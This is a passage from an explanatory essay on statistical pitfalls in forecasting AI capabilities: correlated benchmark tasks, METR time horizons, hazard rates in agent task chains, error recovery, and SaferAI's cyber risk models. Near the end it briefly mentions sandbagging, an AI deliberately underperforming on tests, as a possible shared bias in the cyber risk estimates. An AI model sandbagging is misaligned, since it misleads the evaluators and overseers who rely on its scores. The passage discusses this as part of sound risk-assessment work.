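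Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general score suggests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales all the indices to rise at the same overall pace, so they cannot show whether AI has been improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering. Someone studying whether progress in different fields speeds up and slows down together would therefore need to use the underlying scores.

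### Families of similar tasks

Correlation among similar tasks matters even when only one model is tested. METR's suite for measuring time horizons has about 230 tasks, but many are similar, and METR groups them into about 80 families of one to twenty tasks. A model that fails one task in a family will often fail the others for the same reason.

Statisticians call the number of independent tasks that a correlated set is worth its *effective sample size*. For n tasks that all correlate at r, it is

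effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If we assume a correlation of 0.5 for illustration, twenty tasks are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent tasks. With the same correlation within each family, the whole suite of 230 tasks in 80 families would be equivalent to at most about 119 independent tasks, and fewer the more the families differ in size.

METR uses a simpler correction. When it fits the curve of success against task length, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of twenty then has a total weight of 20/√20, or about 4.5 times that of a task on its own. This is a compromise between counting every task fully, which would be right if tasks in a family were uncorrelated, and counting each family once, which would be right if they were perfectly correlated. The total weight equals the family's effective sample size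 when the correlation is 0.18 for a family of twenty, or 0.33 for a family of four. If the true correlation were 0.5, the largest families would still have too much influence. This seems to matter little in practice, since METR found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

METR estimates the uncertainty around a horizon with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing one to show how much a result would vary with a different sample. METR first draws families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. Drawing single tasks from the whole list instead would count twenty variations of one task as twenty separate pieces of evidence, making the interval too narrow. Even with the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes,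 with an interval from 170 to 729.

That interval reflects the luck of which tasks are in the suite, not uncertainty about future progress. The luck is partly the same for every model, since they all attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains many tasks that suit AI, all the horizons will be too long. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as one of the original paper's main authors explained in METR's notes on the limits of the measure.

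### Uneven abilities and influential tasks

According to METR, horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. This gap is a serious problem for applying a software horizon to office work, but it is weaker evidence against a common factor, because a common-factor model allows some tasks to be far harder than others. If horizons for software and visual computer use doubled at the same moments, they would be perfectly correlated despite the gap. Evidence against a single factor has to come from cases where one model is ahead of another on some tasks and behind it on others, as with Claude and Gemini.

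Krakauer looks for such cases by subtracting the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the subtraction nearly guarantees that average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities of similar spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4.

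His figures with only the time trend removed are more informative. Two benchmarks of routine problem-solving, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs), correlate at 0.90. MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) correlate at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at only 0.47. This pattern fits a general factor with narrower groups beneath it, though 19 models are too few to confirm it.

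Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% after that. The last figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Zhu's more recent and much larger sample still has one dominant factor, although he used different benchmarks.

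A few tasks that depend on the same narrow skill can greatly change an overall score. In March 2026, METR recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, five AI research tasks that mostly involve making something run faster or score higher. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four of these tasks, up from 0% to 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this type of work.

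The four tasks improved together, which may be a correlation that METR's task families don't capture. Their labels suggest that METR puts each task in its own family. If so, the weights and the bootstrap treat them as four unrelated successes.

Changing the task suite can have a similar effect. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the change of tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimates mostly fall within the wide intervals around the old ones, but extrapolating the two trends for several years would give very different dates.

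### Bottlenecks that no model has passed

If every model fails every task in a set, the scores can't show whether the tasks share a bottleneck. Ten tasks that all require one missing ability produce the same zeros as ten tasks blocked by unrelated obstacles, and correlation can't be measured when scores don't vary. If some models have the missing ability and others lack it, scores on the tasks that depend on it will tend to be correlated, and a factor analysis can detect this.

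A score slightly above zero is only a little help in judging how far a model is from success, because the ECI formula gives a wide range of capabilities scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. This error could make a bottleneck look further from being overcome than it is, and it would affect many of the hardest benchmarks at once.

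Some bottlenecks may not appear in the tests. Most benchmark developers, including METR, mainly build tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. If AI lacked some ability that teamwork requires, its measured horizon could keep growing without any sign of the problem.

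Rare obstacles are also easy to miss. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If one task in a hundred requires an ability that AI lacks, 300 independent tasks have a 95% chance of including at least one such task. If the 300 are so similar that they amount to only 100 independent draws, the chance falls to 63%.

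Researchers can test a suspected bottleneck by supplying what the model lacks. METR gives poor perception as one reason why models are so much worse at using a computer by sight. An experimenter could replace the screenshots with accurate written descriptions and run the tasks again. If models then succeeded at most of the tasks, poor perception was the shared bottleneck, and a forecaster should expect those tasks to become possible at about the same time. If models succeeded at only a few, the rest have other obstacles that better perception alone will not remove.

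## Chains of steps that must all succeed

A long assignment is itself a set of smaller tasks. An AI *agent*, a model that works through an assignment on its own with tools such as a web browser, may have to find a file, understand it, edit it, test the result and report back. If one failure anywhere spoils the result, the chance of finishing is an all-of total, and it equals a product of conditional probabilities:

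P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The probability that every step in a chain succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, whatever the correlation between the steps. The *independent-step model* simplifies this by assuming that every step succeeds with the same probability p, however the earlier steps went, so N steps all succeed with probability pᴺ. The chance of finishing falls below one half at 69 steps if p is 99%, and at 693 steps if p is 99.9%. Under this model, an agent that performs single steps almost perfectly can still be useless for long tasks.

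### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to METR's time horizons. Real steps vary in size, so he measured progress in minutes of human working time. He assumed a constant hazard rate, so that every minute's worth of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

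S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. If horizons double every seven months, as METR then estimated, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

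Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve METR uses, with one fewer parameter, although he made no formal comparison. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

People did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply a success rate of 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve. (Ord gives 6.25% for twelve hours, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%, so the gap is wider than he says.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The figures also pool people of different ability, which by itself would slow the decline.

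### A hazard that seems to fall

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard was probably wrong.

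Replacing the constant hazard with a Weibull curve raises forecasts for long tasks and lowers them for short ones. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But if its 50% horizon is two hours, its 99% horizon shrinks from about 1.7 minutes to 6 seconds. There isn't enough data to determine which curve to use for such short tasks. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and it implies a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull estimate. Ord called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and many real uses of AI need that level of reliability.

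### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

A falling hazard suggests that an agent that gets through the start of a task has understood it and will rarely fail later. METR's curve cannot show this because it compares different tasks. METR records whether an agent completed a ten-minute task and whether it completed a four-hour task, but not when an attempt at the four-hour task went wrong.

Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds. An agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard kind and eight hours on the easy kind. Its overall success rate is 71% for one-hour tasks, 25% for eight-hour tasks and 23% for nine-hour tasks. If both kinds are treated as a single process, 29% of attempts appear to fail in the first hour, but only 9% of those that survive eight hours appear to fail in the ninth. The hazard appears to fall by about two-thirds,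 although it never changes on any task, because the agent's successes at eight hours come almost entirely from easy tasks.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks whose hazards are all constant or a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. The curve sets a lower limit on k within tasks but no upper limit, so Hamilton's estimates of k below 1 are not evidence that the hazard falls during a task.

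Running the same task more than once supplies the missing information. In the example, if all eight-hour tasks were equally hard, two runs of one task would both succeed 25% × 25%, or about 6%, of the time. They actually both succeed 12.5% of the time, because the successes concentrate on easy tasks. That is also the agent's success rate for a single run at sixteen hours, and the match is no accident. With a constant hazard, doing a task twice carries the same risk as doing one task of the same kind that is twice as long. With other hazards, the length at which a single run is equally risky changes by a factor of 2^(1/k):

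| Hazard within each task | Two runs both succeed as often as one run on tasks that are … |
|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 4 times as long |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2 times as long |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1.4 times as long |
| Every task always or never solved | equally long |

An analyst can plot the success rates for one run and for two runs against task length, and estimate k from the horizontal distance between the curves.

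### What repeated runs show

Repeated runs of a model on the same task have the same outcome much more often than METR's curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's runs of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for a given model and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. In fact, 83% were unanimous.

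Whether an agent succeeds depends heavily on which task it gets, and less on luck. This affects how much retrying helps. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, eight attempts at one task would include at least one success 99.6% of the time. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, eight attempts at a randomly chosen task have the same 50% chance of success as one attempt.

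Zhao used the same agreement between runs to estimate k in two releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval was entirely within the falling-hazard range in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older release, every interval based on runs started in separate batches was entirely within the rising-hazard range. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, this held for all five models in eight of twelve versions of the analysis, and for three or four of them in the rest. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs about as often as it succeeded in a single run on tasks only about 1.2 times as long. If the hazard were constant, those tasks would be twice as long.

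The newer release supports this less firmly. Nine of its ten strongest models also appeared to have a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. For the other tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate of the human time.

The method also needs several assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

- Repeated runs of a task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. A server fault that spoils several runs at once would make them agree and so imitate a rising hazard. Zhao compared runs started in separate batches to reduce this problem, but some causes can affect every batch.
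- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- Success falls with length along METR's logistic curve.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Without this assumption, k describes how success varies with task length, not what happens during a task.

If the last assumption holds, a high k could mean that mistakes accumulate and make later failure more likely. Otherwise, long tasks may contain harder problems as well as more steps. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, which is difficult to reconcile with a fixed risk per minute of human work.

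Zhao's paper has a single author and states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao checked the proofs and results. Its safer conclusion is the negative one, that a success curve drawn across different tasks can't show that the hazard falls within them, because this conclusion doesn't depend on the repeated-run estimates. To find out how the hazard changes within a task, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

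### Unequal difficulty and the 80% horizon

Differences in difficulty also affect what an 80% horizon means. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, on which a model succeeds 98%, 80% and 20% of the time. One hour is the model's 80% horizon for tasks of medium difficulty. But its success rate on a one-hour task picked at random is 66%, because the hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones raise it.

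Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The 50% horizon was the same for typical and randomly chosen tasks.

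In the comments, people who work with METR disputed the size of this error. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, including unusually hard ones, so the curve should already come close to the figure for random tasks. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not one for typical tasks, but doubted that it was one for random tasks either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had to estimate the human times for 29% of its tasks. The 80% horizon therefore depends on the same weak data as Zhao's results for the newer release.

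### Testing chains against their parts

Unlike METR's tasks, those in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) are divided into steps with known success rates. The researchers work at Postman, which makes software for working with APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data or actions from one another. They generated 13 simulated systems, called worlds, most with a sequence of 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired access token to fetch a reading. Each subtask appears both alone and as part of longer chains, in which some subtasks need an identifier that an earlier one created. Nineteen models attempted each of the 467 tasks five times.

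The models succeeded on 92.9% of attempts at single subtasks. On chains of 20 subtasks, they succeeded 74.4% of the time excluding two worlds in which no model ever completed the chain, and 60.9% including them. To predict the success rate if subtasks were independent, the researchers multiplied the success rates of the separate subtasks in each chain, for each model and world. The prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two, but for chains of 20 it was 41.4%, which is 33 percentage points below the actual 74.4%. A 74.4% success rate over the whole chain corresponds to 98.5% on each of the 20 steps.

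Wan and colleagues warn that their grading explains part of this gap. A chain passes if the agent gets the last subtask right, along with any earlier subtasks that the last one depends on. The agent doesn't have to redo the others, and a typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain made only 14 calls. The effect of the grading is unclear but could be large. On the pooled figures, if success required only about seven of the 20 subtasks, independent failures would produce a success rate close to the 74% observed.

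The researchers think that correlation within runs also explains some of the gap, because a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest. Their results also show strong correlation across models. In the nine worlds behind the 74.4%, models failed 219 of 855 attempts, and 169 of these failures came from two worlds with pass rates of 4% and 18%. In nearly all of these 169 failures, the agent had brought the simulated system to the correct state and then submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. In the other seven worlds, 92% of attempts passed, about the same rate as for single subtasks. The 74% is therefore an average of chains that models nearly always complete and chains that they rarely complete, and hardly any individual chain has a pass rate near it.

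The benchmark's results are also consistent with the finding that repeated runs of the same task agree. For the strongest models, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts was only 2 to 4 percentage points below the average success rate. If a model had an 88% chance of solving each task and its attempts were independent, it would solve only 53% of tasks in all five. Weaker models were less consistent, with a gap of 26 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

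### Errors that spread

Other experiments show that one mistake can make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models carry out long series of trivial steps, looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), larger models in the same family also showed the effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. Hiding older steps from the model also helped, though that is only possible when the task doesn't depend on them. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

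With self-conditioning, the independent-step model can predict too many failed chains, depending on which success rate goes into it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps until its first mistake and at 70% afterwards. Its average success rate over 100 steps is 88%, and using that rate in the model gives a chance of a perfect run of 0.88¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The actual chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, because the lower rate applies only after a mistake. At a given average success rate, more runs have no mistakes when mistakes cluster in the same runs, so positive correlation again makes it more likely that every step succeeds than it would be under independence.

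The example also shows that accuracy can fall without the hazard rising. Accuracy falls steadily over the 100 steps, while the chance of a first mistake stays at 1% per step. Self-conditioning raises the hazard only when the attempt continues after a mistake and that mistake makes a later, fatal one more likely.

A single cause outside the agent can make many runs fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and reports that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Estimates of the agents' skill at single steps would not have predicted these failures, and one change to the filter or the software could have removed the cause from all 26 runs.

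### Errors that agents repair

The independent-step model treats every mistake as final. If an agent instead repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, and the repairs are independent too, the chance of getting past a step rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × r

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time (p = 95%) and never corrects its mistakes has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. If it corrects half of its mistakes, the chance is 60%. A forecaster who measures how often agents make mistakes, but not how often they correct them, will underestimate their chance of completing long chains.

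How often agents recover from errors varies widely between studies. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents operating computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help, often within a few steps. Two language models marked up the errors and three researchers checked every label. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps in conversations that involve many tool calls, and it corrected everything in only 14% of the runs that contained an error. The studies used different tasks and different ways of identifying errors, so the gap between 52% and 19% does not measure how much recovery improves with model size.

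Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures are consistent with those of Duan and colleagues, because a run in which the agent caught its mistake would usually have succeeded and so would not be in a sample of failures.

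Software can help agents recover. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves regular copies of an agent's memory and working environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier state knowing what went wrong. This raised success rates for several models. But restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after going back.

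Recovery is also correlated across steps. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will probably misjudge its own corrections, and if it cannot notice a mistake at step 3, it may not notice it at step 30 either. Using one average r for every mistake therefore has the same problem as using one average p for every step.

### Steps completed and chains completed

Many evaluations give partial credit, so an agent that completes most of a long task scores higher than one that completes almost none of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Such a test measures both the average number of steps a model completes and the share of attempts that reach the end.

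The average says little about the share. Suppose a model completes 15.3 steps on average and can only attempt each step after finishing the one before. At least three explanations would fit:

| What happens | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 95% of the time, independently | 15.3 | 19% |
| Most attempts complete step 16, but none completes step 17, which requires an ability the model lacks | 15.3 | 0% |
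| Attempts either fail at step 1 or go all the way | 15.3 | 48% |

An average of 15.3 steps per attempt is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 48%. The rate can't be higher because each completed attempt accounts for 32 steps.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used partial credit to study how performance changes with task length. They gave ten openly available models 396 tasks, each divided into three to six subtasks with different weights. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for tasks that take people two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The effect of length therefore depends on the kind of task, even when length is measured the same way. An average score of 0.71 could come from agents that complete most tasks and fail badly at the rest, or from agents that do about 71% of every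 task and finish none, so it doesn't show what share of tasks the agents finish.

The difference matters most when a shared bottleneck blocks the chain. If most attempts at the 32-step attack complete step 16 but none completes step 17, better performance on the first sixteen steps will barely change the average and will leave the completion rate at zero. The completion rate might then jump when a new model has the missing ability, provided nothing else blocks the remaining steps. Forecasters can look for a bottleneck by checking where attempts stop, since a bottleneck would stop most of them at the same step, while independent failures would be spread along the chain.

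## From the steps of an attack to the risk of harm

Besides how often an attack succeeds, a forecast of harm depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and how much damage each success does. SaferAI's cyber risk models, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, combine all four. They cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario specifies the type of attacker, target and attack, and the model estimates the economic damage per year.

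### Four factors and a network

In every scenario, the damage is a product of four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If 20 groups make 50 attempts each, 3% of attempts succeed and each success does $2 million of damage, there are 1,000 attempts, 30 successes and $60 million of damage. For a year that is already over, this multiplication is exact as long as each average covers the right cases. Suppose one group makes 90 attempts and succeeds at 10% of them, while another makes 10 attempts and succeeds at 2%. Together they have 9.2 successes in 100 attempts, so the average success rate per attempt is 9.2%. The average rate per group is 6%, which would wrongly give 6 successes.

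The chance that an attempt succeeds is an all-of total, because Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every step of the attack. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and treat each one as either a success or a failure. If an attack could not begin without some preparatory step, they may set that step's probability to 100% and account for failures there by lowering the number of attempts.

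They first estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI, using incident reports and other records. To estimate how AI would change a factor, an expert imagines an AI model that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimates the factor for attackers who have that model. The tasks come from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. They then discussed their estimates with each other and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

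A *Bayesian network* combines the estimates. It is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow points to a quantity that depends on the one before it. For example, a box for snow might have arrows to boxes for a late bus and a late train. Without an arrow between bus and train, the network treats them as independent once we know whether it is snowing. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors that depend on them. A computer draws a value for each box, starting with the scores and following the arrows, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible damage and an average.

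The shared starting point matters when the AI's ability is uncertain. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers are equally likely to have a weak AI, with which they succeed at each step 50% of the time, or a strong one, with which they succeed 90% of the time. Their chance of completing all five steps is 3% with the weak AI and 59% with the strong one, for an average of 31%. Multiplying the average success rate for each step, 70%, across the five steps would give only 17%. A network that draws the AI's ability first and uses it for every step gives the correct 31%. SaferAI's networks have a separate starting box for each benchmark, so they would treat uncertainty about the two scores as independent, although a stronger AI would probably do better on both. This doesn't affect the published results, because they used fixed scores.

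In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### When multiplying the steps is exact

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the exact probability that the whole attack succeeds if each one assumes success at every earlier step. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of success given the benchmark score and success at only the previous step. They argue that this is equivalent because an attack ends as soon as one step fails.

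They are right if nobody can succeed at a step without having passed all the earlier ones, so that success at step 4 implies success at steps 1 to 3. They are also right if the earlier outcomes add no information once we know the latest one. But they say that the list may not follow the order in which attackers carry out the steps, and that attackers may use the same tactic several times. Success at one step then doesn't guarantee success at the steps listed before it.

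The difference can be large. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half from unskilled ones, who succeed 30% of the time. For a given skill level, success at one step is independent of success at the others.

| Probability used for each step | Chance of passing 3 steps | Chance of passing 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 22% | 0.6% |
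| Given success at the previous step only | 34% | 4.5% |
| Given success at every earlier step | 38% | 17% |

Only the last row is correct. Each step eliminates more of the unskilled attackers, so nearly everyone who reaches the tenth step is skilled and has about a 90% chance of passing it. Someone who knows only that the attacker passed the ninth step would put the chance at 75%. Differences between targets have the same effect, because attackers who get through the early steps tend to be facing poorly defended targets.

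SaferAI's models avoid some of this problem because each scenario fixes the type of attacker, the type of target and the AI's ability, but attackers and targets of the same type still differ. In the prompt they published for their simulated experts, Murray and colleagues mention these differences and ask for the average success rate "across all these varied attempts". Any reminder that the attacker has already passed the earlier steps would have to be in the text inserted for each step. A simulated expert that overlooked it would give the probabilities in the first row.

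A tactic that attackers use several times raises a similar issue. If an attacker has to do the same thing on three machines and succeeds 80% of the time on each, the chance of succeeding on all three is 51% if the attempts are independent. But a method that works on one machine will often work on the next, so the true figure may be close to 80%. Murray and colleagues ask the expert for one probability that covers all the uses. This allows for any dependence, but the expert has to work out its effect in their head, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

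Treating every step as necessary can also make the product too low. Some steps improve an attacker's chances without being essential, and a partial success may be enough to continue. Murray and colleagues try to include only steps whose failure would stop the attack.

### Several ways to do one step

Attackers can sometimes choose between techniques for the same step. If they can try all of them and need only one to work, the step's probability of success is an any-of total. Murray and colleagues calculate it with the any-of formula for independent events, as they do for whole attack paths, so the result is too high if the techniques share a bottleneck.

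Suppose two techniques depend on the same weakness, which half of targets have. Where the weakness exists, each technique works 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each therefore works on 40% of targets, and the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.6², or 64%, that at least one works. The true chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²), or 48%. Adding a third technique of the same kind raises the formula's answer to 78%, but the true chance only to just under 50%, because these techniques never work on targets without the weakness.

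The mistake would also mislead defenders. Repairing the common weakness would stop all three techniques, whereas blocking one technique barely changes the attacker's chance of success. But by the formula, blocking one lowers that chance from 78% to 64%, which makes it look worthwhile.

Murray and colleagues describe two ways to handle shared causes. A modeller can add a box for the cause, with arrows to everything it affects, or use a *copula*, a function that links several uncertain quantities without changing the probabilities of each one alone. They left both out of the cyber models for simplicity, so a scenario's estimated chance of success could be too high or too low, because the same attack can contain both alternative techniques and necessary steps.

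### Factors that are high together

Even if the chance of success is right, multiplying it by the averages of the other factors can give the wrong expected damage when errors in the factors are correlated.

If two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 9, each averages 5. If they are independent, their product has a 25% chance of being 1, a 50% chance of being 9 and a 25% chance of being 81, so it averages 25, the same as 5 × 5. If they are always high together or low together, the product is equally likely to be 1 or 81 and averages 41, so multiplying the averages understates the expected product by 39%. With four such factors, the expected product is 625 if they are independent and 3,281 if they are always all high or all low together.

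Disagreement between experts produces this kind of correlation. An expert who thinks AI will greatly help attackers will probably give high estimates for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Suppose one expert puts two factors at 1 and another puts both at 9. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine one expert's 1 with the other's 9, and the average product would be 25. Murray and colleagues instead have it pick one expert at random for each run and take all the factors from that person, which gives an average of 41. This also keeps each expert's estimates together, which matters because an expert's figure for one step may depend on how they imagined the attacker doing the step before.

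However, this method doesn't capture correlation within one expert's uncertainty. An expert who is unsure whether AI will help attackers hardly at all or enormously may give a wide range for every factor. The computer draws a value from each range independently, so it often pairs a high number of attackers with a low chance of success. In the example, if a single expert thought that both factors would be 1 or both would be 9, the simulation would still give 25.

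A consistent bias has an even larger effect. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased total damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

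In the scenario of espionage by a leading state, the simulated experts lowered all four factors slightly when attackers had the AI of 2025, so the estimated damage was lower than without AI. Lowering each of four factors by 10% lowers their product by 34%. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. The simulated experts often replaced the original ranges, which had a long tail of high values, with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowered the averages of several factors, and multiplying them produced a large error in the total.

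The benchmark scores themselves can be a shared source of error. An AI may do worse on a test than it could, either because the testers didn't bring out its full ability or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Every estimate based on the score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues didn't include this possibility in their models, but they expect it would matter more than any other uncertainty if they did.

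Some factors may move in opposite directions. Large companies can pay larger ransoms but usually have better defences, so attackers who target them may do more damage per success but succeed less often. Multiplying the averages of such factors overstates the risk. For example, if two factors are equally likely to be 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, their product is always 9, but multiplying their averages gives 25, which is nearly three times too high. Positive correlation seems more likely for uncertainty about AI, because one advance could raise several factors at once, but the model's users would have to examine each pair of factors to be sure.

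### Costs instead of probabilities

Google DeepMind's method for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities is based on the cost of attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. For example, finding an unknown flaw in a program can take an expert months, so only well-funded groups have been able to carry out some attacks.

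The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. In each, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise. They drew on records of past attacks and experts' estimates of the relative resources each stage requires. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The researchers then tested AI on the skills those stages require. They propose tracking the results like inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks instead of consumer goods.

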